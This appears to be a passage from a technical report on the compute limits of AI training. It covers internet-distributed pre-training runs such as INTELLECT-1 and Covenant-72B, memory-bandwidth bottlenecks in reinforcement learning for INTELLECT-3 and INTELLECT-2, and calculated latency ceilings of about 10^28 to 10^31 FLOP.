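MFU was close to that of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, but the run used only 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 40 per cent of what 112 H100s could have done in 42 days at this MFU, because the run began with four servers and others joined later.

Whenever a server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model. Prime Intellect had tried letting new servers catch up during training, as Meta's returning replicas do, but saw small loss spikes. When four of 12 servers dropped out at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a checkpoint.

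On MMLU, INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5 per cent. Meta's first LLaMA models, also trained on a trillion tokens, scored 35.1 with 7 billion parameters and 46.9 with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3 and the smaller LLaMA scored 78.2. The models were trained on different text, so these scores are weak evidence of how much DiLoCo itself reduced performance.

### Covenant-72B: a run that anyone could join

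Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a dense 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet on 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026 they called the training run the largest of its kind. It used about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1.

Prime Intellect had chosen its contributors, but anyone with a suitable server, normally one with eight B200s, could join Covenant-72B and earn rewards through a blockchain. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 per round. To guard against useless or malicious updates, a validator program measured whether updates lowered the loss on small samples of text. An honest participant's update should lower the loss most on the text that participant had trained on, so the program penalised updates that lowered it more on other text. It also scaled updates by their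 size so that no single one could dominate the average.

The run used H = 30, which meant more frequent exchanges than INTELLECT-1's, but it compressed them much further. Out of every 4,096 changes in the weights, each server sent only the 64 largest, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for the position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits, instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072

That is 146 times less. In earlier tests of Streaming DiLoCo, setting changes to zero made models noticeably worse. Covenant's software therefore keeps whatever it does not send and adds it to the next round, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

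Each round had 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the servers could train 94.5 per cent of the time. The stated bandwidth limits do not fit this result. Each server's update is about 2 gigabytes, and each server has to download 19 others. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, the downloads would take ten minutes. A limit of 500 megabytes (4 gigabits) per second would explain the 70 seconds, but that is much faster than a typical home connection.

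The 94.5 per cent is a share of time and does not measure how fast the chips calculated. Each server trained on 11.8 million tokens per round, which works out at about 530 teraFLOP/s per B200, less than a quarter of its 16-bit peak. Some servers may have finished their steps early and waited for the 20 minutes to end.

Lidin and colleagues compared the resulting model with others, this time without giving any of them example questions, so INTELLECT-1 scores lower on MMLU here than in its own report. LLM360 K2 is unrelated to Kimi K2.

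| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| LLM360 K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
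| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, with little more than half the compute. Better training text, including a final phase with instructions, code and mathematics, probably helped. Without a comparison run on the same text in one cluster, it is unclear how much the slow links reduced the model's quality, but its scores make a large reduction unlikely.

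### Links between a company's own sites

A company can also keep ordinary synchronous training and pay for a faster link. At 1.6 terabits per second, a speed Ethernet equipment is starting to support, the 140 gigabytes in the example would take 0.7 seconds to send. The backward pass takes about two thirds of a one-second step, so most of the exchange could happen during it. Synchronous training avoids the loss gap, but a fault at one site still holds up all the others.

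Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) says Microsoft and Google are building linked gigawatt-scale data centres so that one training run could use several. It estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could train at 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s, assuming 8-bit arithmetic and an MFU of 30 per cent. At that rate, the site could do all the arithmetic for training Covenant-72B in under half an hour.

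Google's Virgo network, introduced in 2026, joins the data centres on one campus into a single system, with separate networks for traffic between chips, between servers and between buildings. Like the network between Meta's adjacent buildings, it avoids the limits of a single building, but it does not help if the whole area is short of power. Tom's Hardware reports that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for longer distances, and warns that delay, congestion and lost packets will keep distant clusters from working as a single cluster.

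### How much of the limit remains

For a company with a few large sites, DiLoCo seems to remove most of the interconnect limit. The loss gaps with two to four sites were tiny, links of a few gigabits per second were enough for Google's run, and each site can hold a full copy of the model. The main uncertainty is model size, because frontier models are far larger than any for which Google has published a comparison.

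Researchers disagree about how much bandwidth larger models will need. In the simulations for Streaming DiLoCo, the requirement stayed roughly constant or fell as models grew, because each step took longer. But developers normally use more chips to train larger models, and Epoch AI assumes that the number of chips grows with the square of the model's size. Exchanges then become more frequent in proportion to the model's size to the power 0.7, and the data sent in each exchange grow in proportion to its size, so a model ten times as large would need about 50 times the bandwidth. Making the 70-billion-parameter example ten times as large would raise its average from about 0.6 to 28 gigabits per second, which a company could easily provide but most volunteers could not.

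Volunteers also have to fit the model into memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a copy of Covenant-72B takes 1.15 terabytes, nearly twice the memory of each server that trained INTELLECT-1. A trillion-parameter model would need 200 H100s at every site.

Contributors can avoid this by splitting the model into pipeline stages, as in *Agora* (2026). A central program assigns each newcomer to a stage, because the stage with the fewest machines limits the speed of the run. But the contributors must send a vector for every token. With vectors of 8,192 16-bit numbers, a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second can send vectors for about 460 tokens per second, and a trillion tokens would take one such pipeline almost 70 years. Pluralis Research, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compresses the vectors up to 100-fold. At 100-fold compression, the same pipeline would take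 about eight months.

Spreading a run over more sites also makes its compute less effective. Epoch AI estimates from the results of Charles and colleagues that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued to 10,000 sites, the run would need about six times the compute of a centralised one. That extrapolates far beyond the eight sites tested, and the real figure could be higher, since the original DiLoCo experiment gained very little from going from 8 to 64 sites.

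Total compute is the largest obstacle for training runs over the internet. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest of these runs used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for internet runs, and used 80 times less compute than Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI also estimated that Covenant's network was about 300 times slower than the one at the Fairwater site in Atlanta. The batch size and round time that Lidin and colleagues published imply that it was several thousand times slower.

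The compute used in training runs over the internet has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that if both rates held, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but it doubts that volunteers can sustain this pace. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At that rate, a 100-day run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train Llama 3 405B. Investment on the scale of the Bitcoin network, about $30 billion of equipment, would pay for a gigawatt-scale site and a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

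Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet are unlikely to catch up this decade. This matters for regulation because governments can find a few enormous data centres much more easily than thousands of scattered servers. Companies that spread a run over their own sites would still be fairly easy to monitor, since each site is large and the links between them are dedicated.

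## INTELLECT-3: memory bandwidth in reinforcement learning

In pre-training, all the text exists before the run starts. Developers now usually follow pre-training with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own training text and learns from scores on that text. It generates one token at a time, and the chips must read its weights from memory again for each token. Memory bandwidth can therefore limit most of the chips in this stage, leaving much of their arithmetic capacity unused.

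*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The software picks a batch of tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions. The model writes several answers to each task, and a checking program scores them. The training software then subtracts the task's average score from the score of each answer. If 4 of 16 answers are correct and a correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The update makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely, and the updated model answers the next batch of tasks. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

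### Reading 70 gigabytes for every token

Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters runs on eight H100s, with its weights stored as 8-bit numbers. The weights take 70 gigabytes, and the eight chips together can read 26.8 terabytes per second from their memory. Reading all the weights once takes

70 × 10^9 / (26.8 × 10^12) = 2.6 milliseconds

The model must finish generating each token before it starts the next, so it can generate a single answer at no more than about 380 tokens per second. A 10,000-token answer takes at least 26 seconds.

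The arithmetic for one token takes far less time than reading the weights from memory. Each weight requires one multiply-accumulate, and the eight chips can do 8 × 10^15 of these per second, so 70 billion take 8.75 microseconds. If the chips generated only one answer at a time, they would use about 0.3 per cent of their arithmetic capacity.

The solution is to generate many answers at once, so that the chips read each weight once and use it for all of them. Reading the weights takes 2.6 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for each answer's next token takes 8.75 microseconds, so arithmetic becomes the limit at about 300 answers. This threshold is the H100's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, counted as a number of answers. Pre-training reaches the threshold easily, because the chips can process thousands of tokens of an existing text at once.

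The estimate does not include the all-reduces between the eight chips. A model with 80 layers needs 160 of them per token, which would add 0.8 milliseconds if each took 5 microseconds.

### The attention state

A batch of 300 works only for short texts. To generate each token, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the same text, which it keeps in memory to avoid recomputing them. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and 8 sets of values, and each set contains 128 numbers per token. That makes 163,840 numbers per token. At 8 bits per number, a text of 8,192 tokens takes up 1.3 gigabytes.

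The weights leave about 570 of the eight chips' 640 gigabytes free for attention state, which limits how many answers the chips can hold at once. The chips also have to read the attention state for every new token, and unlike the weights, it can't be shared between answers to different tasks. The table shows the maximum generation speed when the chips hold as many answers as fit.

| Tokens in each text so far | Attention state per text | Texts that fit | Tokens per second, eight chips | Share of peak arithmetic used on the weights |
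|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.16 GB | 3,479 | 114,000 | about 100% |
| 8,192 | 1.3 GB | 424 | 17,800 | 16% |
| 32,768 | 5.4 GB | 106 | 4,400 | 4% |
| 65,536 | 10.7 GB | 53 | 2,200 | 2% |

When a text is longer than about 1,400 tokens, reading its attention state takes longer than multiplying its next token by all the weights. Beyond that length, memory bandwidth is the limit at any batch size. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, so they spend most of their time past this length. Attention adds some arithmetic, but only 8 multiply-accumulates for each byte read, while an H100 must do about 300 per byte to use its full arithmetic capacity.

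Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches, because the chips have to read nearly all the weights but each token uses only a small share of them. A model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token, needs about nine times as many answers being generated at once as a dense model on the same chips.

### Why long answers leave chips idle

In synchronous reinforcement learning, the update waits until every answer in the batch is complete. Reading the weights takes as long for one answer as for 300. If 299 of 300 answers stop after 2,000 tokens and one continues to 30,000, the first 299 finish in about 5 seconds, counting only the time spent reading the weights. The chips then spend another 73 seconds generating the one remaining answer.

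Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which generation took about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and more than 90 per cent of a synchronous training step. In their own tests it took 49 per cent, rising to 58 per cent when the model generated longer reasoning. They attribute these lower figures to shorter answers. The share also changes during a run, because models tend to generate more text as training continues.

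In tasks that involve tools, generation also has to wait for the tools to run. A model that repairs software may edit a file, run the tests and read the results many times before it finishes. Its attention state has to stay in memory during the tests, or the chips have to compute it again afterwards.

### How INTELLECT-3 divided its chips

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained an open model of moderate size, the mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters mentioned above. The starting point was GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pre-trained model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Prime Intellect first trained it on example answers, many written by DeepSeek-R1, and then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science, logic, web research and software repair.

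The cluster had 512 H200 chips. The H200 is a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic rate but more memory (141 gigabytes) and higher memory bandwidth (4.8 terabytes per second). For reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect used 60 servers with eight chips each. It assigned 44 servers to writing answers and 16 to training, which gave the best throughput.

Each step used 256 tasks with 16 answers each, and texts could be up to 65,536 tokens long. A step took about 1,500 seconds, or 200 chip-hours, so the cluster could complete about 58 steps a day. Both training stages and the trial runs took two months in total, but Senghaas and colleagues do not say how much of that time was reinforcement learning.

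The division of chips shows that generation uses their arithmetic capacity less efficiently than training does. Generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as training on it. If the model had trained on every token it generated, generation would have needed a quarter of the total arithmetic, but it had almost three quarters of the chips. Each generating chip would then have done about an eighth as much arithmetic as each training chip. The real difference was probably smaller, because the software discarded some answers before training.

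A batch of 4,096 answers spread over 44 servers is about 93 per server. By the calculation above, this model would need roughly 1,800 answers in progress per copy to keep H200s busy, even before counting the attention state. Prime Intellect could have had more answers in progress than one batch contains, but long texts would have made it hard to come close to 1,800.

Even if all 4,096 answers had reached the maximum length, each generating chip would have produced only about 510 usable tokens per second. Multiplying those tokens by the weights takes 12 teraFLOP/s, just over 1 per cent of an H200's 16-bit peak. Computing attention over such long texts and generating the discarded answers would raise this percentage, but it would remain far below the 40 per cent typical of pre-training.

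Long texts also strained memory on the training chips. With full recomputation, the software stores one vector of 4,096 numbers per token for each of the model's 46 layers. For 48,000 tokens at 16 bits, that comes to

46 × 48,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 18 gigabytes

Context parallelism would have allowed longer texts, but it halved the number the cluster could process at once and reduced accuracy in Prime Intellect's tests. The team instead moved the stored vectors to the servers' ordinary memory, which raised the maximum length to 72,000 tokens and lowered MFU by only about 0.1 per cent.

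The programs that test the model's code were another bottleneck. Prime Intellect ran more than 4,000 isolated test environments at once, and with standard server software each command could take 2.5 seconds to start. The team wrote a system that sends commands directly to the environments.

### Training on old answers

Asynchronous training avoids most of the waiting by running generation and training simultaneously on separate chips. While the training chips calculate an update, the generating chips continue with slightly outdated weights. The drawback is that the model learns from answers generated by an earlier version of itself.

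INTELLECT-3's software keeps the batch full by starting a new task whenever the model finishes all its answers to an old one. After each update, the generating servers pause briefly, load the new weights and resume their half-written answers, so several versions of the model can contribute to one answer. The software discards answers written by more than eight versions, so at 1,500 seconds per step an answer can take up to about three hours. A step took more than twice as long when the servers did not load new weights mid-answer. In its announcement, *INTELLECT-3*, Prime Intellect calls asynchronous training the only practical way to scale up reinforcement learning on long tasks.

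The software also has to correct for the difference between the old model, which generated the answers, and the new model being trained. For each token, it divides the new model's probability by the old model's. If the old model gave a token a probability of 10 per cent and the new model gives it 30 per cent, the ratio is 3 and the token counts three times as much in the update. INTELLECT-3's software ignores tokens with ratios below 0.5 or above 5, and ignores the whole answer if any token's ratio is below 0.00001.

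These limits are necessary even when both models have the same weights, because generation and training use different programs, which round numbers differently and can give noticeably different probabilities. Senghaas and colleagues warn that this mismatch can crash a run after several days. In a trial with answers up to eight steps old, one of two training methods collapsed while the other remained stable, so the delay a run tolerates depends on the method.

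Small experiments suggest that moderate delays do little harm. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on answers generated up to four training steps earlier, and its rewards rose as fast as in synchronous training. The test used texts of at most 2,048 tokens, so it is weak evidence of how delays affect a model 70 times as large that generates text for hours.

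INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 84.6 for GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own finished version of the same base model. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 69.3 compared with 61.5, but on the science questions of GPQA it led by only 1.1 points. Prime Intellect's example answers also differed from Z.ai's, so the comparison reflects each company's full training procedure and does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed. Test scores were still rising when reinforcement learning ended, and Prime Intellect later continued the training to produce *INTELLECT 3.1*.

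### INTELLECT-2: generating answers over the internet

Servers that generate answers to different tasks don't need to exchange data with each other. In Prime Intellect's tests for INTELLECT-3, generation speed grew in proportion to the number of servers once each ran independently. Generation therefore works much better over slow links than pre-training, in which every copy of the model has to share its gradients or outer gradients.

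Prime Intellect had used this approach earlier to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. A central cluster did all the training, and volunteers' computers around the world generated the answers used in it. The starting model was QwQ-32B, which its developers had already trained with reinforcement learning.

The volunteers had to receive new weights once per round, after the cluster had made eight updates. Sending the 62 gigabytes of weights took 14 minutes on average, a rate of 590 megabits per second. Relay servers passed the weights on in pieces, so volunteers could start downloading before the servers had the whole file.

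The volunteers had to send back much less data. A round used 4,096 answers, and the longest target length was 10,000 tokens. At 4 bytes per token, 4,096 answers of that length take about 160 megabytes. The volunteers also sent short numerical summaries of the model's internal vectors, which a validator program used to check that they had used the right weights. Checking an answer can be up to 100 times as fast as writing it, because the text already exists and the chips can process all its tokens together.

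While the new weights were in transit, the volunteers' computers kept generating answers with old ones, so the answers were at least two rounds old when the cluster trained on them. In the run with shorter answers, a batch was ready 22 minutes after the weights arrived, and training on a batch also took 22 minutes. With longer answers, these times were 29 and 21 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues report almost no idle time in either run, although the training chips in the second run could have waited up to eight minutes per round if successive batches did not overlap.

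Volunteers' machines also need less memory than they would for pre-training. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take 64 gigabytes at 16 bits, and the attention state takes some more, while the full training state takes about 512 gigabytes.

Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation took 4.5 times as much arithmetic as training. Training on a token takes three times the arithmetic of generating it, so this would mean that the volunteers generated more than 13 tokens for each one the cluster trained on. That seems a lot to discard, even though the software kept requesting answers until it had enough tasks with both right and wrong ones. The figure may instead compare the capacity of the chips used for generation with that of the chips used for training.

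INTELLECT-2 scored only slightly higher than QwQ-32B, with 78.8 against 76.6 on AIME 2024 and 64.9 against 64.8 on AIME 2025, and it became slightly worse at following instructions. Training was also less stable than in smaller models. Gradient norms rose steadily at 32 billion parameters, and the team had to clip them at 0.1, which delayed the instability but didn't remove its cause.

Larger models make it harder to overlap the transfer of weights with computation. A trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits and would take seven and a half hours to transfer at 590 megabits per second. With steps as long as INTELLECT-3's, the answers would be at least 18 steps old, well beyond the eight versions Prime Intellect allowed. A 10-gigabit-per-second link would cut the transfer to 27 minutes, or about one step.

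### What more reinforcement learning buys

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how results improve with compute. Most of their runs trained a dense model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using 80 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, 64 for generation and 16 for training. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 problems held out of training, with 16 answers to each.

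The share of correct answers, R, followed an S-shaped curve as compute, C, increased:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B determines how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, B was 1.7. With that value, the model has made 76 per cent of its total gain at twice C_mid, 91 per cent at four times and 98 per cent at ten times, so training much longer adds little.

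Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 hours of the run to predict a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, and the full run levelled off near 65 per cent. The power law normally used for pre-training would have predicted 100 per cent from the same data.

Asynchronous training that continuously updated the generating chips reached nearly the same performance ceiling as a method that generated answers in large batches, and it used less compute because the chips spent less time waiting. The best results came from letting the training chips run up to eight steps ahead. In early trials, calculating the model's final layer at 32 bits raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent by reducing the mismatch between generation and training. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens also raised the ceiling, though it slowed progress at first, so it is hard to avoid the demand on memory bandwidth by keeping answers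 short.

A larger model helped more. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found in a controlled setting that a model's pre-training loss strongly predicted its performance after reinforcement learning. Pre-training limits therefore still matter for developers who spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

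Few runs get far enough to show a ceiling. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1, a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, kept improving in proportion to the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that this simpler rule and the S-shaped curve both fitted its data almost perfectly. Predictions for twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but less reliable in programming and planning.

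### What closed laboratories have not disclosed

According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI released no details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. They cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3, and a similar increase from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. These figures do not show how either company divided its chips between generation and training, how old its answers were when it trained on them, or how much of the chips' arithmetic capacity it used. Of the two open examples, INTELLECT-3 used 2.75 generating chips per training chip and Khatri's group used four.

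Without that information, outsiders can't reliably convert chip-hours into FLOP. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 H800-hours, or 3.75 per cent of its pre-training compute, but that percentage compares hours, not FLOP. If the chips spent most of those hours on generation, running at a few per cent of peak throughput, the share of FLOP was much smaller. For a closed model, an estimate that assumed 40 per cent utilisation throughout could be several times too high.

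## The calculated ceiling: 10^28 to 10^31 operations

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked in 2024 how large a training run could become with the chips and networks of the time if a developer could buy any number of them. An experiment would have taken millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model of training and a program that searches for the fastest way to split a given AI model over a cluster. For a three-month run, they found that data movement starts to slow the chips substantially at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, compared with the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3 405B. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, the run could not finish in three months with any number of chips.

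### Two chains that more chips cannot shorten

A training run must process layers in sequence within each update, and updates in sequence across the run. Extra chips can split the tokens of a batch or the columns of a matrix, but they cannot start layer 50 before layer 49 has finished. Pipeline parallelism doesn't remove this dependency, because each microbatch still passes through every layer in turn.

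Each calculation in these chains takes a minimum time, however small the matrices are. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on an A100 with Nvidia's standard library, none took less than about 4.5 microseconds, because the chip needs time to start and finish each job. Exchanging the results with other chips takes several more microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed a total of 9 microseconds for the multiplication and the exchange.

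These delays hardly matter in current runs. During Falcon-180B's training, a typical multiplication took about a millisecond. Under the same assumptions, latency limits a training step for Llama 3, which has 126 layers, to no less than 4.5 milliseconds, while its actual steps took about 6.2 seconds. But a larger model needs more tokens. Unless the batch size grows as fast as the number of tokens, the model also needs more updates, and each must take less time for the run to still finish in three months.

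### The latency bound

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simplified the transformer to a stack of L blocks with two matrix multiplications each, which covers most of the arithmetic. They could then calculate the largest possible run in four steps:

1. An update goes through 2L multiplications in the forward pass and 2L in the backward pass. If each takes at least t_L, the update takes at least 4 × L × t_L.
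2. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters needs 20N tokens. With b tokens per batch, that makes 20N/b updates.
3. The whole run therefore takes at least 80 × N × L × t_L / b. If the time available is t, the largest possible model has N = (b/L) × t / (80 × t_L) parameters.
4. Training takes three multiply-accumulates per token for each active parameter. If the model has E times as many total parameters as active ones, the work is 3 × (N/E) × 20N, or 60N²/E.

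Substituting the largest N into the last expression gives

T = 3/(320 × E) × (b/L × t/t_L)² multiply-accumulates

For a dense model, E is 1. With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 layers, three months (7.8 million seconds) and 9 microseconds, T is 1.1 × 10^31 multiply-accumulates, or 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP. The model would have 430 trillion parameters and train on 8.6 quadrillion tokens, in 2.2 billion updates of 3.6 milliseconds each. Training would require more than a billion H100s, even at their full 8-bit speed.

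The formula squares most of its inputs, so small errors have large effects, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the result is approximate. Halving the latency would allow a run four times as large. A tenfold reduction, to 0.9 microseconds, would raise the bound 100-fold. They think technology like today's could achieve about that much at most, since 0.9 microseconds is only a few times as long as a chip takes to read from its own memory.

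Nine microseconds is optimistic for a large cluster. In OpenAI's tests of MRC, a tiny message took at least 5.1 microseconds to travel between two network cards, and an all-reduce needs at least two messages in succession, or 10.2 microseconds. Adding the 4.5 microseconds for the multiplication gives 14.7, which lowers the bound to about 8 × 10^30 FLOP.

The bound also depends on the number of tokens per parameter. For the same compute, a smaller model trained on more text needs more updates, and repeating the derivation with other ratios shows that the bound is inversely proportional to this ratio. At Llama 3's 39 tokens per parameter, the bound is about half as high as at 20, and at 200 it is a tenth as high. Developers could raise the bound by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but they would get a worse model for their compute.

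A run at the latency bound would also waste much of its chips' capacity. To keep a pipeline with one block per stage fully busy, a developer needs about 2L microbatches per update. A chip does two multiplications per microbatch in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, for a total of 12L per update instead of 4L. Each update takes three times as long, so the largest model has a third of the parameters and uses a ninth of the compute. The bound for efficient runs is therefore about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP.

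### Why bandwidth runs out first

The efficient bound assumes that developers can split the work into multiplications of only 9 microseconds without making the chips wait for data. On an ordinary H100 cluster they can't. Suppose a server with eight chips holds a square piece of a weight matrix, with d rows and d columns, and multiplies it by the vectors of m tokens. Over the forward and backward passes, it does 6 × d² × m multiply-accumulates and receives about 8 × d × m numbers from other servers. Smaller pieces therefore need more communication for each unit of arithmetic. If C is the server's arithmetic rate and B the rate at which it receives numbers, the two take equally long when

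d = 4C / (3B)

A server with eight H100s does 3.96 × 10^15 multiply-accumulates per second and receives 2 × 10^11 16-bit numbers per second, so d is 26,400. Memory bandwidth sets a minimum for the number of tokens. The chips have to read and rewrite the accumulated gradients for every microbatch, and this takes longer than the arithmetic if a microbatch has fewer than 591 tokens. The smallest piece of work that keeps the server busy therefore takes

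26,400² × 591 / (3.96 × 10^15) = 104 microseconds

A latency of 104 microseconds is almost 12 times the latency of 9 microseconds. Putting it into the formula for efficient runs gives 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model trained with that much compute would have about 13 trillion parameters. Training it in three months would take more than 6 million H100s at the speed each chip reached for Llama 3.

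Nvidia's SuperPOD joins many H100 servers through NVLink, whose faster links reduce d to 5,900. Pieces that small also fit into the processor's own memory, so the chips no longer have to fetch them from high-bandwidth memory for every microbatch. Latency then becomes the tighter limit. The racks of 72 chips that Nvidia now sells should have a similar but weaker effect. By the same formula, B200s in such racks, each with a 400-gigabit connection to the cluster, could train efficiently up to about 3 × 10^29 FLOP if the links inside the rack are fast enough.

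The full simulation also includes several levels of memory, two levels of network and pipeline idle time. The table shows how large a three-month run can get before utilisation falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

| Hardware | Dense models (FLOP) | Mixtures of experts (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^27 |
| A100 | 3 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
| H100 | 2 × 10^28 | 7 × 10^28 |
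| H100, latency ten times lower | 1 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^28 |
| H100, NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10^29 | 7 × 10^29 |
| H100, NVLink speed and latency ten times lower | 5 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^32 |
| H100, unlimited network bandwidth and latency ten times lower | 9 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^32 |

The H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its arithmetic speed improved more than its memory and network speeds. For dense models, lower latency alone raises the limit fivefold and faster links alone raise it 20-fold, but both together raise it 2,500-fold, because improving only one soon makes the other the bottleneck. The limit with both improvements is above 2 × 10^31 operations because a tenfold cut in latency also raises the absolute bound.

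### What the model ignores

In the simulation, chips never fail and always run at the same speed. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call failures in clusters of a million or more GPUs a serious but probably manageable problem. At the failure rate Meta gives for 100,000 chips, a cluster of 6.4 million would have a failure every 17 seconds, and at the lower rate of Meta's 32,000-chip job, one every 47 seconds. A run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP could not stop for a ten-minute restart of the whole job after every failure, so it would need something like Meta's method of restarting one replica, with far less disruption per failure.

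Most of the other omissions also make the limits look too high. The model assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens and that each token goes to only one expert per layer, whereas DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight. It leaves out the operations that compare tokens in attention. It also assumes that chips never need to recompute activations, which is reasonable for clusters with so much memory.

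New training methods could raise the limits. With DiLoCo, sites wait for one another less often, but each site must still make its own updates one after another. Optimisers that make more progress per update would reduce the number of updates needed, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph doubt that the best-known candidates, which use the curvature of the loss, will ever be practical for the largest runs.

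### How fast the batch can grow

The bounds depend on the square of b/L, the number of tokens in a batch for each layer, so the assumed batch size has a large influence on the result. A larger batch helps by averaging out noise in the gradient, and this matters less once the gradient is accurate. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that an update with batch size b lowers the loss by

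ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + b_crit / b)

where ΔL_max is the reduction an unlimited batch would achieve. At the critical batch size, an update achieves half of this maximum. Doubling the batch raises the share to two thirds, so twice the work brings only a third more progress.

As a model improves, detecting its remaining errors takes more text. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the critical batch size depended on the loss and not on the size of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore assumed that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, the part of the loss that a perfect model would avoid. Under the scaling law from Hoffmann's group, the reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power −1/6, so the critical batch size would grow roughly as compute to the power 1/6. The number of layers in the group's models grew at a similar rate, so the simple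 formula can treat b/L as constant.

A DeepSeek paper from 2024 found that batch size grows much faster, as compute to the power 0.33. Starting from 4 million tokens at 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the batch at 2 × 10^28 FLOP would be about 27 million tokens under the first rule and 160 million under DeepSeek's. With DeepSeek's rule, the simulated limit for dense models on H100s rises from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. The effect is so strong because a larger run allows a larger batch, which allows a still larger run. The simple formula gives a smaller increase, about three orders of magnitude instead of five.

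Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider DeepSeek's rule rather optimistic, partly because many of the models behind it were trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. DeepSeek also measured the batch size that gives the lowest loss, not the critical batch size, which is usually larger and may grow at a different rate. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) draws the same distinction and says that the cost of experiments has severely limited research on the best batch size.

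The most direct measurements come from *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024), which tested models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It defines the critical batch size as the point at which a model needs 20 per cent more text to reach the same loss than it would with a small batch. Enlarging the models and the training text together tenfold roughly tripled the critical batch size. Enlarging only the models raised it by about a fifth, whether they were made deeper or wider. The amount of text therefore seems to matter much more than the number of parameters, and *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) came to the same conclusion.

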